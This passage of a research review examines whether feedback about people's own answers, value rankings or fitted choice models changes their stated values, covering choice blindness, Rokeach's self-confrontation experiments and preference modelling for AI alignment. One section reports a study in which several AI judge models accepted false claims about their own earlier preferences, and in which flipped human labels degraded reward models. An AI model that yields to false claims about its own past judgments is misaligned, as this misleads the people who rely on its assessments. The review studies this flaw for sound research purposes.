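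Studies conflict on whether people notice swaps they don't report. Johansson and colleagues describe an experiment in which people's pupils widened when they reported a swap but not when they failed to report one, which suggests that they had missed it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), by contrast, presents evidence from pupils and behaviour that people covertly detect some of the swaps they don't report. In Argentina, Rieznik and colleagues found that people were less confident in altered answers than in real ones, even when they had not noticed the alteration. So "undetected" in these studies means only that people did not object, and some of them probably sensed that something was wrong.

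The setting may also matter. Participants corrected 12% of the alterations in the New York experiment and 41% in its online version. Strandberg points out that people hardly expect ink on paper to change, but they have all used faulty websites. The online version also gave fuller instructions and had no experimenter watching, so its higher rate could reflect less social pressure, more care or less trust in the record.

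Forgetting is a simpler explanation, and it probably accounts for much of the acceptance. Few people can remember exactly where they marked 12 scales, and trusting a sheet that appears to be in one's own writing is sensible. But someone with a settled view on taxing the rich should be able to see that 15% is wrong, even if they don't remember writing 93%. When people accept such an answer, they have either failed to consult their opinion or trusted it less than the record. Bem's self-perception theory predicts that people will rely on the record when their own feelings are unclear.

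None of these follow-ups lasted longer than about a week. Johansson and colleagues mention one longer test, in which Sharot and colleagues followed people who had made "blind" choices between holiday destinations. Some of the resulting changes in preference were still present up to three years later. People were choosing between places they had rated about equally, so the finding may not extend to opinions on which they had taken a side.

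It would also help to know whether people keep a new opinion after learning that it rests on a trick. The election researchers revealed the trick but did not ask participants a third time how they would vote. Their notes suggest that some participants were glad to have their old views back, including one who exclaimed, "I'm not a social democrat after all!" Participants who had used the false score to correct a mistake would have had no reason to feel relieved.

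### Swapped choices between AI responses

AI developers who use reinforcement learning from human feedback often ask people which of two responses is better. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people notice when someone swaps these choices. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After four of the comparisons, the next page labeled the response they had rejected as the one they had selected, and asked them to explain why it was better. Workers objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 objected to none.

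For example, one participant chose a response that discussed the planet Venus to explain why Lucifer is called the morning star. The next page showed a rival response that wrongly described Lucifer as a planet. The participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Such clear confabulation was less common than the 91% suggests. Only 21% of the explanations drew on the swapped response, while 34.5% described the response the person had really chosen and 35.5% were too vague to match to either. In total, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, including nine who described the manipulation afterwards although they had never objected to it. The 91% therefore includes people who accepted the swap, people who remembered their choice but said nothing, and probably some who were hardly reading.

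The result suggests that developers cannot verify a recorded choice by showing it to the rater and asking for an explanation, because many raters would defend an error. It does not mean that 91% of the choices used in training are wrong, because participants made their choice before the swap, and a developer would normally record that original choice. Wu did not test whether the swaps changed what people chose later.

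In a separate experiment, Wu tested how wrongly recorded choices affect reward models, which learn from human choices to give better responses higher scores. Wu trained two small reward models on data in which a set share of the choices had been reversed at random. Reversing 10% lowered the smaller model's accuracy at predicting people's choices by less than one percentage point, which a developer could easily overlook. But reversing only 16% of choices for the smaller model, and 33% for the larger, halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses. Reversing choices between closely matched responses did far more damage than reversing easy ones. If people's preferences on close pairs are also the easiest to alter, tests that reverse choices at random will understate the damage. Nobody has measured how many real training choices are unstable in this way, so these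 figures show how sensitive the models are to wrong choices, not how common such choices are in real data.

Using AI models as judges would not necessarily avoid the problem. Wu told 15 models that they had preferred the response they had in fact rejected. Nine almost never accepted this while their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. When Wu asked for a choice without reasons, four models became significantly more likely to accept the false statement, and one went from accepting it 1.5% of the time to 52%.

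### What this implies for accurate feedback

These experiments support the construction account by showing that a false record of people's answers can change the opinions they report, and that part of the change can last for at least a week. But in several of the studies, participants rejected about half of the false answers, as the correction account predicts, and their opinions on those issues hardly changed. Both accounts seem to hold within the same group of people, depending on how strongly they feel about an issue.

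The findings also suggest that when someone agrees with a summary of their values, that is only weak evidence that the summary is accurate. In New York, people justified false scores about as often as others justified real ones, and a listener could not have told from their fluency or sincerity which scores were real.

The results from false feedback do not show that people who change their minds after accurate feedback are only confabulating. People who trust a record of their own answers are misled if someone has tampered with it, but usually nobody has. When the record is accurate, they end up with a correct belief about what they said and can then decide whether they still agree.

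None of these experiments can show whether the accuracy of feedback matters, because none compared true feedback with false feedback that was equally far from what people had reported. In the Swedish study, the false scores contradicted people's voting intentions while the true ones mostly matched them, so the large difference between the groups could be due to how surprising the scores were rather than whether they were true.

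Most of the follow-up measurements also concerned faces, policies or votes. The 2012 questionnaire did include moral principles, but the researchers did not ask people to rate those principles again before revealing the trick. In 2018, Strandberg and colleagues said it was an open question whether people would become more altruistic, fair or patriotic after arguing for false beliefs about their own values.

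## Showing people a ranking of their own values

In 1966 the social psychologist Milton Rokeach and his colleagues at Michigan State University began a series of experiments on changing people's values. They asked students to rank 18 values, told them what such rankings might reveal, and asked them to rank the values again weeks or months later. Because the students were reporting their values, these experiments address the main question more directly than studies of gambles or photographs.

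Other psychologists changed people's attitudes by getting them to act against those attitudes, or by exposing them to the conflicting views of others who mattered to them. Rokeach wanted to make people aware of an inconsistency they already had but had not noticed. He thought the important conflict was between how people see themselves and how they think they are behaving, and that people would change because they were dissatisfied with themselves. His explanation is a version of the correction account.

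### What happened in a session

*Feedback of Information as a Determinant of Value Change* (McLellan, 1974), a doctoral thesis from the same group, describes the procedure, now called value self-confrontation. Students first ranked 18 goals, including freedom, equality, happiness and a comfortable life, by moving gummed labels up and down a page. They then guessed how Michigan State students ranked the goals on average. The experimenter showed them the real averages for 298 students, which put freedom first and equality eleventh. He or she then suggested that these students cared much more about their own freedom than about other people's.

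After comparing this ranking with their own, students said whether they sympathised with the civil rights movement and had taken part in it. They then saw how earlier students with different answers had ranked the two values:

| | Active in civil rights | Sympathetic but not active | Not sympathetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of freedom | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Rank of equality | 5 | 11 | 17 |

The experimenter suggested that opponents of civil rights wanted freedom for themselves but did not care about other people's freedom. Students compared their own rankings with the table, answered questions about the session and marked whether they were satisfied with where they had ranked each value.

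A student who had ranked freedom second and equality fourteenth could see that their answers resembled those of people the experimenter had just described as selfish, although nobody told the student that they were selfish.

The experimenter's interpretation is easy to dispute. The survey defined freedom as "independence, free choice" without specifying whose, so someone could rank it first because they wanted everybody to have it. A person who ranks equality eleventh out of 18 desirable things may still care about it deeply.

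### Changes that lasted more than a year

In the largest of the early experiments, a control group ranked their own values and saw nothing else. The table shows how many places each value rose on average.

| | After 3 weeks | After 3–5 months | After 15–17 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality, full procedure | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Equality, control | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Freedom, full procedure | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
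| Freedom, control | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The last follow-up included 176 students who had gone through the procedure and 147 controls. The researchers recorded behaviour outside the experiment for up to 21 months. According to McLellan, students who had gone through the procedure were significantly more likely than controls to do things such as join the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. Their racial attitudes had also become more favourable by the second follow-up, though not by the first.

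A demand effect cannot easily explain all of this. A student might rank equality higher to please an experimenter, but is less likely to join an organisation for that reason many months later. Most of the choice blindness experiments, by contrast, followed people for a week or less.

The procedure did not work for every value. Waddell adapted it for black students at a southern university, hoping to make them more militant. He presented "a world at peace" as an obstacle to helping black people and "a black value system" as the value that should replace it. The students' rankings shifted that way immediately, but the groups he tested three and six weeks later showed no effect. McLellan suspects that the immediate shift was a demand effect, and that the students had never seen themselves as people who should care less about peace.

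### Taking the procedure apart

Rokeach's students saw their own ranking of values, a summary of other students' rankings, and a message about what the numbers meant. The control group ranked their own values but saw neither the summary nor the message, so the early results cannot show how much each part mattered.

McLellan tested this by leaving out one part at a time. He recruited 300 white undergraduates, 287 of whom completed the experiment. They ranked the values, attended one of five randomly assigned sessions three weeks later, and ranked the values again after another four weeks. To disguise the purpose of the final test, he told them he had revised the survey in response to their comments.

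The last two columns show how many places higher each group ranked the values at the end than the control group did, after adjusting for earlier rankings.

| Group | Own ranking | Other students' rankings | Message | Equality | Freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.87 | 0.88 |
| No own ranking | No | Yes | Yes | 0.82 | 1.42 |
| No peer rankings | Yes | No | Yes | 0.28 | −0.20 |
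| No message | Yes | Yes | No | 0.25 | 0.23 |

The full procedure again raised both values. It also did so when students did not rank their own values during the session, although the effect on equality was only marginally significant. Without either the peer rankings or the message, the procedure had no detectable effect.

Students' own rankings may have had some effect. The gain in equality was about one place larger with them than without, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.6 places, so it could be chance, and the gain in freedom was smaller. In an earlier experiment, Rokeach and McLellan had found the two versions equally effective. Even the students who did not rank their own values that day had done so three weeks before, so they could probably remember roughly where they stood, or work it out as they looked at the tables.

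McLellan thinks people need to see other students' rankings because the value labels are vague. Rokeach had reported that many people found the ranking difficult and were often sure they had done it "more or less randomly". People who believed that could easily dismiss an awkward result as meaningless. Seeing that the labels gave a believable picture of their fellow students might persuade them that their own ranking meant something too. Students may also have moved their rankings towards what they thought others valued.

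The version without peer rankings differed in other ways, so we can't attribute its failure to the missing rankings alone. Students saw what the experimenter expected people for and against civil rights to value, instead of real figures, and they found the session less thought-provoking than the other groups did. Still, they heard much the same moral lesson and knew what the experimenter thought of people who ranked equality low. If the other groups had changed their rankings only to please him, this group should have changed theirs too.

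### What people made of the numbers by themselves

The 62 students in the group without the message saw both tables and wrote down what they thought the figures meant. Only 21 contrasted freedom for oneself with freedom for others, as the experimenter did in the full procedure. This contrast was drawn by 12 of the 17 students who had ranked both values high, but only one of the 16 who had ranked both low.

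McLellan concludes that the students who had the most to learn from the figures defended themselves against the lesson. This may be true of some, but he counted an interpretation as "correct" only if it resembled the experimenter's. One student suggested that white people did not care about equality because they already had it, which is also a reasonable explanation of the table. Someone who cares little about equality also has less reason to think of the contrast. The safer conclusion is that people can interpret the same ranking very differently.

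The students' dissatisfaction gives some support to Rokeach's theory. In the full-procedure group, those who were dissatisfied with where they had put equality later moved it by 4.3 places on average, compared with 1.6 for those who were satisfied. In the group without peer rankings, the figures were 2.6 and 1.6. These averages count moves in both directions, and students who were unsure of their ranking might have moved equality more anyway.

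About a third of each group were unhappy with their ranking of equality, and the full procedure did not make significantly more people dissatisfied. The groups differed in the direction people moved equality. Students who had not seen the peer rankings moved it by about two places on average, but the moves up and down nearly cancelled out, leaving a net rise of 0.2. Students who went through the full procedure moved it by about 2.5 places, with a net rise of 1.5. Being unhappy with their own ranking does not seem to have been enough to lead people to a particular answer.

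A message can also change how people rank a value when nobody shows them their own ranking. In *Value Change, Perceived Instrumentality, and Attitude Change*, Hollen gave students a short written argument for "a world of beauty" a week after they had ranked their values. In it, they read that the general public ranked this value low and that young, educated people ranked it higher. The students ranked it higher immediately afterward, and the subgroup Hollen retested a month later still did. McLellan argues that the message worked by making students see a gap between their values and their view of themselves. Hollen regards it as ordinary persuasion, which is the simpler explanation.

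### Whether any message will do

If people change because they notice an inconsistency, the method should work with other values and political issues. A 1970 experiment tested this with another 116 Michigan State students. For one group, the experimenter replaced freedom with happiness, so the message implied that opponents of civil rights wanted happiness only for themselves. For a second group, the experimenter also replaced civil rights with labour unions. Both versions used real figures from earlier students.

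| Rise in equality | After 2 weeks | After 6 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness and civil rights (52 people) | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Happiness and labour unions (37 people) | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| Control (27 people) | −0.2 | 0.5 |

The message about civil rights worked as well as Rokeach's original, but the one about unions did no better than the control. One explanation is that students were stung by the suggestion that they were as selfish as opponents of civil rights, but few minded being compared to opponents of unions. The groups were small, and the figures for unions were less striking, since opponents of unions ranked equality thirteenth and opponents of civil rights ranked it seventeenth. Even so, the result is a problem for Rokeach because it suggests that his method either depends on a particular accusation or works only where people already have strong ideas about what kind of person they should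 be.

In Rokeach's own experiments, students ranked freedom higher afterwards even though the experimenter had implied that they cared too much about their own freedom. The way he presented the averages may explain this. Freedom appeared first in the table because it had the best average rank of the 18 values, but that does not mean that most students put it first. In the 1970 experiment, its average rank was about fifth. Typical students would therefore have thought that their peers valued freedom more than they themselves did, and may have moved it up to match. If so, part of the effect Rokeach reported came from a misleading group summary.

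### Raising one value lowers its opposites

A ranking has a fixed number of places, so if equality rises, another value has to fall. Rokeach had no theory that predicted which values would fall. McLellan found no significant differences between his groups in any of the 16 values ranked alongside freedom and equality, so the losses seem to have been small and spread across several values.

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz later proposed that values form a circle, in which neighbouring values serve similar motives and opposite ones conflict. For example, someone who wants to be both humble and influential will often have to choose. Concern for other people's welfare is opposite personal success and power, and independence and novelty are opposite tradition and social order. Surveys in more than 70 countries fit this pattern.

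In *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values*, Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues used self-confrontation to test whether changing some values would affect others around the circle. They asked 175 students at Cardiff University to rank 16 values, and analysed the results for 166. Four groups saw an invented average ranking for Cardiff students, with a different family of values at the top for each group. The students in these groups compared that ranking with their own, read a flattering description of people who held the top values, and wrote down why students might hold them. A control group did a memory task. Everyone then ranked 16 new values, four from each family.

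One group had learned that their fellow students prized loyalty, equality, helpfulness and a world at peace. On average, these participants ranked other values from the same family, such as honesty and social justice, 2.3 places higher than they had ranked the first set. Opposing values, such as wealth and authority, fell by 2.6 places, while the two unrelated families of values barely moved. The other three groups showed the same pattern for the families of values they had learned about. In a ranking, some values must fall when others rise, but this doesn't explain why nearly all of the loss fell on the opposing values.

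Because the second list contained none of the original values, people could not copy the order they had seen. But they ranked it only minutes later, and the figures that influenced them were false. They had also read a favourable description of people with the promoted values, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of seeing one's own ranking. It mainly shows that feedback about one value can change the reported importance of others that nobody mentioned. Researchers who measure only the value they gave feedback on will miss such changes.

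Values also seem to change in this pattern outside the laboratory. *The Structure of Value Change* found that when people's values changed over time, compatible values rose together and conflicting ones fell. Values changed more in people who had been through more life-changing events.

### From rankings to body weight

Schwartz and Inbar-Saban (1988), in *Value Self-Confrontation as a Method to Aid in Weight Loss*, looked beyond survey answers to test whether the method could help people lose weight. They first found that people who had succeeded in losing weight, unlike those who had failed, valued wisdom more than happiness. They then randomly assigned 87 overweight adults to self-confrontation, a discussion group or no treatment. The self-confrontation group ranked their own values and learned how the values of successful and unsuccessful dieters differed.

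They lost more weight over two months than either of the other groups, and kept it off for another year. Their rankings suggested that they had come to value wisdom more relative to happiness, and that this had helped them lose weight. Participants can change a ranking to please an experimenter much more easily than they can lose weight, and the discussion group helps to rule out the effect of extra attention. But participants may have treated the information about successful dieters as advice. No group received that information without also ranking their own values, so the trial cannot show what their own rankings added.

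### How often change lasts

These long-lasting effects are surprising, because psychologists usually expect values to return to where they started. In *The Dual Route to Value Change*, Bardi and Goodwin argue that a single challenge normally changes values only temporarily, because people tend to remember events that fit their existing values and reinterpret those that don't. A lasting change usually requires repeated reminders, though one event can be enough if it makes people think hard and connect the value to many parts of their lives.

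Reminders might explain Rokeach's results. American students around 1970 constantly heard arguments about racial equality, so a student who had just decided to care more about it would have had many chances to remember that decision. A student who moved "a world of beauty" up their ranking might have had fewer. If so, the effect of the same session could fade sooner when people talk less about the issue.

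Recent research does little to settle the matter. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) reviews 25 experiments published since 1992 that used Schwartz's theory. Only the Cardiff experiment used self-confrontation. The review describes only two experiments with delayed follow-ups, one after four weeks and one after three months. In the four-week experiment, 58 students attended a half-hour session on either kindness or personality. The kindness group read evidence that people are kinder than most of us assume, recalled helping someone and wrote an essay in favour of kindness. They still valued concern for others more a month later, but the session did not depend on seeing a ranking of their own values.

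Other experiments in the review changed people's reported values just by asking them to write down their reasons for holding them. Bardi and Goodwin explain that people often treat their values as truisms and have never thought about why they hold them. People who already had good reasons did not change their reported values. The construction account would predict this change in people with weakly supported views, so a session can change someone's values by making them think, even without feedback.

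### The ranking without the message

None of these experiments shows that seeing one's own ranking, without a message, changes the values people report. McLellan's control group came closest to testing this, because they ranked their own values and then saw the student averages with no comment about any particular value. Four weeks later, equality had fallen about 0.4 places in their rankings and freedom had risen about as much, but neither change was statistically significant. Rankings also hardly changed in another group, who could compare their own ranking with the student averages and the civil rights figures.

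A small effect could still exist. Even for the group that saw their own ranking and the message but not their peers' rankings, the margin of error allows for equality rising by a little over one place. But there is good reason to expect little effect, because the students had written the ranking themselves a few minutes before, so it told them almost nothing new. A summary worked out from their choices about particular cases could have surprised them by conflicting with what they said they valued.

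## Showing people a model of their own choices

How much people learn from seeing weights fitted to their choices depends on how well they already know their priorities and whether the model describes those priorities correctly.

### How well people know their own weights

Psychologists test how well people know their own judgment by having them judge many cases, estimating from those judgments how much weight they gave each piece of information, and asking them to state the weights themselves. Harries (1995) reviews this research in *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management* and calls people's self-knowledge moderate. The weights people state usually correlate with the estimated ones but predict their judgments less well.

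Some people may know their priorities without being able to put numbers on them. In *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, Reilly and Doherty (1992) allowed for this by showing participants sets of weights fitted to different people and asking them to find their own. The judgments in this study and an earlier one were about job offers and possible roommates. According to Harries, participants found their own weights far more often than they would have by guessing.

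To recognise their own weights, people also need to know how those weights differ from everyone else's. In one condition, participants used 12 unrelated pieces of information, and their stated weights had an average correlation of 0.69 with the fitted ones. In another, the 12 pieces were related to each other as they would be in real life, and the average correlation was 0.92. Yet participants recognised their own weights more often in the first condition, probably because their judgments varied more from person to person.

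Harries repeated the test with 32 British family doctors, about ten months after they had judged how likely they would be to prescribe drugs for a series of imaginary patients. Each doctor looked at 12 bar charts of fitted weights, one of them their own, and picked the three they thought most likely to be theirs. By guessing, they would have included their own chart 25% of the time. They included it 57% of the time for cholesterol-lowering drugs and 40% for drugs to prevent migraine. They did about as well, at 60% and 40%, with charts of the weights they had stated themselves.

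Harries points out that doctors may have succeeded without self-knowledge, by picking the chart closest to what the profession considers good practice, which would sometimes have been their own. Doctors whose stated weights were closer to their fitted weights were not significantly better at finding their chart.

The doctors also overrated some kinds of information. On average, only about four of the 12 or 13 available facts affected a doctor's decisions. Their importance ratings matched the facts they chose to look up more closely than the facts they used. Participants in the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues may have done something similar when they scored some features as influential even though their choices did not rely on them.

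More recent evidence suggests that introspection is more accurate than earlier studies indicated. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had Americans make 100 choices between homes to rent. Each home had nine features, such as its size and the quality of its kitchen. Participants then reported how much they had cared about each feature. In two versions of the experiment, the average correlation between the weights a person reported and the weights fitted to their choices was 0.80 and 0.86. For choices between films it was 0.57. The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, and their average guess was 0.44.

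About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report. Without these people, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. People were worse at describing how they had combined the features. Between 35 and 47% correctly reported which of three common shortcuts they had used, compared with about 17% expected by chance.

Morris and colleagues then showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observers for accuracy. The observers' correlations were lower than the choosers' own by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. This counts against applying Bem's self-perception theory to such choices, because people who learned their priorities only by watching their own choices should know no more than a careful observer. However, Bem limited the theory to cases where people's feelings give them little guidance, and choosing a home may not be such a case.

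The experiment made self-knowledge easier in some ways, because participants knew from the start to pay attention to how they were choosing and saw the features laid out in a table. Even so, their accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and people who considered themselves introspective were no more accurate than others. Morris and colleagues warn that people may be less aware of what drives choices that affect others, or less candid about it.

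If people already have a fair idea of their weights, seeing them should make little difference. In *To thy own self be true* (Youmans and Stone, 2005), people estimated the incomes of respondents to an American survey and then received feedback. Information about how they made their judgments had little effect on accuracy by itself. Information about the task helped, and the two together helped most. Income estimates have a right answer, whereas someone who learns how heavily they weigh life expectancy has to decide for themselves whether that is too much.

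### When the model misdescribes the person

These tests of self-knowledge mostly treat the fitted weights as correct. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that researchers are comparing two estimates, one inferred from a person's judgments and the other from the person's own description, so either could be wrong when they disagree.

The standard model adds up weighted features, but only 40% of the participants in the experiments on homes and films chose that way. Suppose someone deciding who gets a kidney considers only whether a patient has any dependants, so one child counts as much as four. A model with a single weight per dependant can't represent this, because it treats the difference between one child and four as three times as important as the difference between none and one.

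Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, designed a model that allows for such rules. The model first transforms each feature, for example by reducing the number of dependants to "some" or "none", then adds up the results. One feature can also change how another counts. They fitted the model to kidney choices that Boerstler and colleagues had collected.

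According to the new model, one participant cared much more about whether a patient had any dependants than about how many, and considered extra years of life only when the patient had no dependants. A standard model showed that dependants were important to this participant but included neither rule. It still predicted 76% of the participant's choices correctly, compared with 78% for the new model. Across all participants, both models were 90% accurate in one dataset, and their accuracies were 89% and 90% in the other. A developer who checked only predictive accuracy would therefore have no reason to suspect that a model misdescribed how people made their choices.

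The small gap in accuracy also makes it hard to be sure the new model is right about this participant. Better evidence comes from simulated people whose rules the researchers had written. One simulated person gave patients one point for having dependants and one point for having waited more than six years. The new model recovered both thresholds, which would be hard to infer from the standard model. Cousins and colleagues say studies still need to test whether real users can interpret the models.

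Some priorities may be impossible to find in pairwise choices, whatever model the researchers fit. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, consider priorities that apply to a whole set of decisions. For example, a person might want half of all kidneys to go to patients over 50. If ten kidneys are available, we can write this priority as a score for the full set of decisions:

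u = −(share going to older patients − 0.5)²

Suppose two of the first nine kidneys have gone to older patients. Giving the tenth to an older patient raises older patients' share to 30%, for a score of −0.04, while giving it to a younger one lowers that share to 20%, for a score of −0.09. The person should choose the older patient. If seven of the first nine have gone to older patients, choosing the younger patient scores higher by the same margin.

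In an ordinary experiment, participants see one pair at a time and do not know where the other kidneys went. If they give equal weight to every possible allocation of those kidneys, their reasons for choosing the older patient and the younger one cancel out exactly. The fitted weight for age will then be zero, which suggests to anyone who sees it that they do not care about age, although they care a great deal about how kidneys are shared between age groups. Flanigan and Si prove that even the most extreme priorities of this kind can be impossible to detect from pairwise choices.

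Forced choices can also hide a conflict between priorities. In Flanigan and Si's model, a person adds up the reasons for each option separately. If both totals are high and about equal, as in a choice between saving their mother and saving 1,000 strangers, the person is in conflict. If both are low, as in a choice between hitting an old sandwich and a plastic bag, they are indifferent. A standard model uses only the difference between the totals, which is close to zero in both cases. In simulations, letting people report that they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their priorities accurately.

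Mathematics and simulations can show what a fitted model may miss, but not how many people have priorities of this kind. They also show that someone who rejects their fitted weights is not necessarily mistaken about themselves, because the weights might fit most of their choices and still leave out a rule they followed or a conflict they felt.

### Random assessments before and after choosing

People might accept such a description even when it is wrong. Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, told people what an AI had concluded about their priorities in allocating kidneys. There was no AI, and the conclusion each person read was chosen at random. In every pair of patients, one would live longer after the transplant and the other had more dependants, so each choice favoured one feature over the other.

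In the first experiment, 91 people made ten choices and then read that they cared "a lot" about either life expectancy or dependants. They then made the same ten choices again in a new order. Neither group's choices moved towards the factor it was told it cared about (p = .30 for life expectancy and .54 for dependants), and the choices before and after were nearly identical.

In the second experiment, with 322 people, the assessment came before the choices. Participants first rated 14 statements about whether other features, such as race, should affect who gets a kidney, and were told that an AI would use their ratings to assess them. Most then read that they cared more about life expectancy than dependants, or the reverse, and some of them also had to say immediately whether they agreed. A control group read no assessment. Everyone then made 20 choices.

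The third experiment, with 369 people, had the same basic design, but some participants read that the assessment came from an AI and others that it came from a test made by "expert psychologists".

| Experiment and assessment | People | Choices favouring life expectancy | p-value against control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second: none (control) | 65 | 45% | |
| Second: life expectancy | 66 | 56% | .056 |
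| Second: life expectancy, asked if they agreed | 60 | 56% | .057 |
| Second: dependants | 64 | 40% | .307 |
| Second: dependants, asked if they agreed | 67 | 49% | .85 |
| Third: none (control) | 77 | 40% | |
| Third: life expectancy, from AI | 80 | 45% | .15 |
| Third: life expectancy, from psychologists | 74 | 60% | < .001 |
| Third: dependants, from AI | 75 | 42% | .67 |
| Third: dependants, from psychologists | 63 | 42% | .75 |

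Only one result in the table is strong. People who believed that psychologists had found them to care more about life expectancy favoured it in 60% of their choices, 20 points more than the control group. They favoured it more often than people who read the same assessment from an AI did (p = .01). Chan and colleagues suggest that participants may have seen a psychologist's test as better evidence about themselves, or may simply have responded to the word "expert".

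The evidence that people followed the AI is weak. In the second experiment, both p-values for life expectancy are just above the usual threshold of .05, even with one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would roughly double them, to about .11. The researchers also made four comparisons with the control group, which increases the risk that at least one will look promising by chance. When they repeated the AI assessment in the third experiment, the difference shrank from 11 points to 5 and could easily have been due to chance.

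The paper gives standard deviations of 10 to 13 points for the groups in the second experiment, but individuals must have varied much more than that. If they hadn't, a gap of 11 points would have been more than five standard errors wide and the p-value would have been tiny. When the researchers split the groups that had to say whether they agreed, the standard deviations were 23 to 30 points.

Comparing people who read opposite assessments would be a fairer test than comparing either group with the controls, because both groups read something about their priorities. In the second experiment, people told that they favoured life expectancy chose it 16 points more often than people told that they favoured dependants. The gap was 7 points among those who first had to say whether they agreed. In the third experiment, it was 3 points for the AI and 18 for the psychologists. Chan and colleagues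 do not report statistical tests of these gaps.

In both experiments, the researchers excluded people who could not remember their assessment, and in the third they also excluded those who forgot its source. Nobody in the control group could be excluded this way, because they had no assessment to remember. If people who took the assessment seriously were more likely to remember it, excluding those who forgot would exaggerate its effect.

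In the second experiment, of the people told that they cared more about life expectancy, 49 agreed and 18 disagreed. (These add up to 67, although the paper lists 60 people in that group.) Of those told the opposite, 46 agreed and 21 disagreed. The researchers assigned the assessments at random, so if everyone had a clear priority and recognised it, the two rates of agreement should add up to about 100%. They add up to about 142%, so roughly four in ten people would have agreed with whichever assessment they got.

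The others seem to have already had a view of their own priorities to check the assessment against. People who rejected the claim that they cared more about dependants went on to favour life expectancy in 81% of their choices, compared with only 19% for people who rejected the claim that they cared more about life expectancy. Chan and colleagues had predicted that disagreeing would provoke people into choosing against the assessment. A simpler explanation is that people with strong priorities rejected an assessment that didn't fit them and then chose as they would have anyway.

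### Why the timing might matter

Before reading their assessment, participants in the first experiment had chosen ten times between a patient with no dependants and 20 years to live and a patient with four dependants and fewer years. Many could have settled on a rule, such as choosing the patient with dependants unless that patient had less than eight years to live, and then used it to answer the same ten questions again. Participants in the second experiment had not yet compared life expectancy with dependants, so the assessment may have given them a place to start.

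Both the correction account and the construction account can explain this. People who have already chosen can compare an assessment with their choices and see when it is wrong, and they have less need to infer their priorities from it. On either account, a false description should have more influence before people have worked out what they think.

The experiments do not isolate the effect of timing, because Chan and colleagues changed several other things between the first and second. In the second, people read that they cared *more* about one feature than the other, whereas in the first they read only that they cared a lot about one, which someone could accept without changing any choices. The pairs in the second experiment were also more varied and harder to settle with one rule. The first experiment had no group that repeated the choices without an assessment, and only 32 people in it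 read that they cared about life expectancy. A direct test would randomly assign people to read an identically worded assessment either before or after a first set of choices.

If the assessment affected anything, it affected people's judgments. Nobody measured whether people later rated life expectancy as more important when asked directly. No group received an accurate assessment, which Chan and colleagues suggest might have had a stronger effect. The results are therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a developer fitted a real model to 60 choices and showed it to the person who made them. That person would have had even more practice than the participants whose judgments did not change, but the model would also be more likely to describe the person correctly.

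### Choosing between a learned model and written rules

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) showed people models of their own choices and let them decide whether those models should represent them. The researchers spent a year working with 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit whose volunteers drive donated food to organisations that need it. Someone has to decide which organisation gets each donation, and the neediest may be a long drive away. The researchers asked donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff to help design an algorithm that would recommend where each donation should go.

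For every donation, each participant's model ranked the possible recipients on the participant's behalf. The algorithm combined the rankings with the Borda rule, which gives an option more points the higher it appears in each ranking. If a model misdescribed a participant, that participant's vote would support recipients they did not want.

Participants repeatedly chose between two possible recipients, and the researchers trained a model on these choices. Participants also built a second model by writing explicit rules. When they compared the two, ten of 15 chose the trained model to represent them and five chose their own rules.

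This could mean that people's choices express their priorities better than rules they write down. Someone writing rules has to decide in advance how many extra miles a poorer neighbourhood is worth, but may find that easier to judge when comparing two actual cases. However, 13 of the 15 had supplied new choices after writing their rules. For them, the learned model may have reflected what they had worked out while writing, so the comparison did not test intuition against reflection.

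The study had no control group that made new choices without first writing rules, so it is unclear whether writing the rules changed the later choices. It is also unclear whether participants preferred the learned model because it described them better, because it came from more recent answers, or because a computer-learned model seemed more impressive. The researchers could have tested this by including another participant's learned model among the options, much as Reilly and Doherty did with fitted weights.

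Lee and colleagues report that participants felt confident that their models represented their beliefs. This confidence matters for whether people accept an algorithm as fair, but it may not mean the models were accurate, since participants in Chan's experiment also often agreed with descriptions that had no basis. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the way people build their models may influence the beliefs they express. The process also helped to reveal inconsistencies in how the organisation's managers made decisions, which is useful even if the models did not perfectly represent the people who built them.

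### Letting people reject their own answers

Health economists show people a simpler summary when they ask the public how bad different illnesses are. The EQ-5D questionnaire describes a person's health on five dimensions, including mobility, pain and anxiety. To value a state of health, interviewers ask how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in that state. An answer of seven gives the state a value of 0.7.

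After valuing several states, people see the states ranked by their answers. In this step, called the feedback module, they can flag any state that seems misplaced. For example, someone who ranked severe pain above moderate pain, with everything else the same, might flag one of the two. They do not value the flagged state again, but researchers can leave that answer out of their analysis.

People check particular answers in the module, which is easier than deciding whether a set of weights describes them. The module also keeps the original answers, so researchers can compare the values with and without the flagged ones. But that comparison measures only how removing answers affects the data. If people flag the answers that are obviously out of order, the remaining ones will look more consistent even if seeing the ranking hasn't changed anyone's view of how bad the states are.

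To measure whether seeing their rankings changes the values people report, researchers would have to ask people to value the states again and compare their answers with those of a control group that was also asked twice but saw no ranking. They could also swap two states in some people's rankings before showing the rankings to them, then check whether people flag the swapped states more often than the others.

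## Showing people a value profile inferred by an AI

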